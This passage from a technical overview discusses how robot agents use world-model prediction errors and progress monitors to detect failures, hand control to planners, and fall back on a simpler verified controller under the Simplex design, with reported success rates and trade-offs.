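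Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, use prediction errors to decide which sensors to trust. They mostly test Dreamer, which acts from a reactive policy. At each step, its world model forms one estimate of the current latent state from past observations and actions, and another that also includes the new observation. The *surprise* is the difference between the two, which they measure as

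$$\mathrm{KL}\left[q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)\,\|\,p(z_t \mid h_t)\right],$$

where $z_t$ is the latent state, $h_t$ the history and $x_t$ the new observation. The KL divergence is 0 when the two estimates are identical. If surprise is abnormally high, the agent looks for the set of sensors that produces the least surprise and ignores the others. It trains with randomly missing sensors so that it can still act on what remains.

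An agent with a single sensor can't switch to another, so it checks how well its world model can reconstruct each image. If the reconstruction error is more than five standard deviations above the usual average, the agent tries to clean up the image. If the cleaned image also fails the test, the agent ignores it and acts on its own predictions until it receives a usable image. These predictions gradually drift from reality, so this works only for short interruptions.

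The five-standard-deviation threshold would give a false alarm about once in 3.5 million steps if the errors followed a normal distribution. Without that assumption, the rate is only guaranteed to be at most 1 in 26. A designer therefore has to measure the false-alarm rate and remeasure it in new surroundings.

In simulated driving and navigation, the method generally kept rewards higher under sensor noise than the alternatives. In the tests with several sensors, at least one always worked, so those tests did not cover a fault that affects every sensor. Zollicoffer and colleagues also applied the method to Cosmos, a model that generates video. With 75% of the input corrupted, the method raised the average quality score of the generated video from 0.755 to 0.810. That score doesn't measure whether a robot using the video would succeed.

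Ignoring surprising observations could be dangerous when they are correct. If a child runs in front of a car, the camera image that shows the child may differ more from the world model's prediction than the reading from a sensor that missed the child. The single-sensor test also wouldn't detect a weak motor, because an image of an arm that is too low can still look normal.

### What happens after the alarm

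Crosby and colleagues' monitor checks for a loss of progress instead of a prediction error. In one example, π0.5 has to open the middle drawer but reaches for the top one. An accurate world model would predict this movement correctly, so a prediction-error alarm would stay off. The monitor estimates how close the policy is to completing the task, based on 200 earlier runs of the same policy on that task, each labelled a success or failure. When progress looks poor, a planner takes over for a few actions. It searches for a state from which π0.5 is likely to succeed, then hands control back.

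π0.5 succeeds in 98% of runs on these ten tasks, so the researchers made them harder by changing the arm's starting pose and the positions of objects. Over 3,000 runs, the combination raised success from 72.6% to 81.5%. The monitor triggered in 94% of the runs that π0.5 would have failed and in 16% of those it would have completed. The planner rescued 369 failures but turned 102 successes into failures.

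The monitor therefore found nearly all of the failures, but the planner fixed fewer than half of them. Some failures came from errors in the world model. In one task, the model predicted that the robot would successfully grasp a thin wine bottle, but the robot sometimes knocked it over. Success on that task fell by one percentage point.

On a real robot that had to open a lunchbox, the success rate rose from 40% (120 runs) to 60% (50 runs). Because planning took time, 20% fewer commands fit within the 30-second limit. The robot succeeded in all 16 runs where the monitor never triggered and in 14 of the other 34.

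Much of this benefit may be available without planning. On four of the simulated tasks, the original π0.5 policy succeeded in 65.2% of runs. Retraining it on its own successful runs raised this to 78.2%, while the combination reached 80.9%. Unlike the combination, retraining requires access to the policy's parameters.

After an alarm, FAVOR uses a vision-language model to compare the predicted image with the current one and write a short new instruction, such as "pick up the orange juice bottle". The WAM follows this instruction for up to 64 actions at a time, then returns to the original task. FAVOR does this at most once per run, so a lasting fault could undo the correction.

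FAVOR raised the success rate from 97.85% to 98.10% on LIBERO, or ten more successes in 4,000 runs, and from 72.60% to 72.98% on LIBERO-Plus, or about six more in 1,698. As with the cart, replanning did little good without new information. When the WAM instead replanned under the original instruction after the same alarms, it gained about three successes on LIBERO and none on LIBERO-Plus.

STORM needs no alarm because it searches before every decision. It succeeded in 51.0% of runs, compared with 47.9% for CogACT, the policy that proposes STORM's actions. With 24 runs on each of four tasks, that is 49 successes compared with 46, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

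| Design | What the model predicts | What changes the agent's behaviour | Effect on performance | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labiosa and Hanna | exact future states | a learned choice based on uncertainty and progress | 4% to 59% less time than the best fixed plan | half a time unit per planned step |
| Crosby and colleagues | compressed future images | poor estimated progress | success from 72.6% to 81.5% | 108 ms per plan |
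| Qin and colleagues | images after every fourth action | mismatch with the camera image | success from 97.85% to 98.10%, and from 72.60% to 72.98% | no timings |
| *STORM* | video and reward | a search at every decision | success from 47.9% to 51.0% | eight simulations per decision |
| Zollicoffer and colleagues | the next latent state or image | surprising sensor readings | higher rewards under sensor noise | no timings |

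### More successful or more predictable

Crosby and colleagues' results suggest that a monitor can improve failure calibration by helping a supervisor identify which runs are likely to go wrong. Their simulation figures imply that about 97% of runs without an intervention succeeded, compared with about 55% of those with at least one. A supervisor could therefore leave the robot alone until the first alarm and then watch it closely.

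Adding the planner also makes the robot harder to predict. It changed the outcome of 471 of the 3,000 runs, mostly for the better, so someone who had learned exactly which starting positions π0.5 fails from would now be wrong in about 16% of cases. To forecast the robot's movements, an observer now needs to understand the policy, the planner and the monitor that switches between them.

Switching can also make behavior less repeatable. If the monitor's score is close to the threshold, a slight difference in lighting can decide whether the planner takes over, so two runs from the same starting position may look quite different. Crosby and colleagues compared each starting position with and without the planner, but didn't repeat runs of the combined system from the same position, so the size of this effect is unknown.

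Two controllers that each work well alone can even fail when an agent alternates between them. Suppose a robot's hand has a position error $p$ and a tilt error $q$. At each step, the reactive policy removes the tilt but leaves a position error of $2q$. The planner removes the position error but leaves a tilt of $2p$. Either controller alone brings both errors to 0 within two steps. If they take turns, starting with the reactive policy and a tilt of 1, the errors develop as follows:

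| Step | Controller | Position error | Tilt error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | reactive policy | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | planner | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | reactive policy | 8 | 0 |
| 4 | planner | 0 | 16 |

Real controllers are unlikely to interact this badly, but the example shows why testing each one separately isn't enough. Keeping the same controller for at least two steps would solve the problem here, but the agent would then take longer to respond to a new fault or recover from a false alarm.

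### Letting the simpler controller take over

The designs above give control to the more complicated controller when there is trouble, whereas the *Simplex* design, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, gives it to the simpler one. A complex controller, which could be a planner or a VLA, normally runs the system, and engineers don't have to prove that it is safe. Instead, they prove that a much simpler controller is safe by working out a set of states from which it can always keep the system safe. A switch makes the simple controller take over before the system can leave that set.

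Suppose the cart from the safety filter example approaches the edge of the table at 1 metre per second, so it needs 0.5 metres to stop. If the switch checks the cart every 10 ms, the cart can travel 1 centimetre between checks, so the switch has to apply the brakes with at least 0.51 metres left (slightly more if the complex controller could be speeding up). If the cart had to wait 5,230 ms for a planner to decide to brake, it would need 5.73 metres. With Simplex, a slow planner can delay the task but doesn't make the cart less safe.

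The simple controller also makes the cart's response to trouble easier to predict. An observer knows that the cart will brake near the edge, even without knowing what the planner would have done.

The backup needs a proof, or at least a simple enough task that engineers can check it thoroughly. Crosby and colleagues also tested a learned backup controller meant to keep the robot in states from which it could still complete the task. It lowered average success across four tasks from 65.2% to 59.2%. On one of them, it turned 7 failures into successes and 80 successes into failures.

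Like a safety filter, the switch relies on a model, so worn brakes or a faulty position sensor can make it act too late. Switching earlier helps, but the simple controller then interrupts the task more often. Some systems also cannot safely stop. A cart can brake and wait for help, but a drone that has lost a rotor needs a backup controller that can land it with the remaining rotors.
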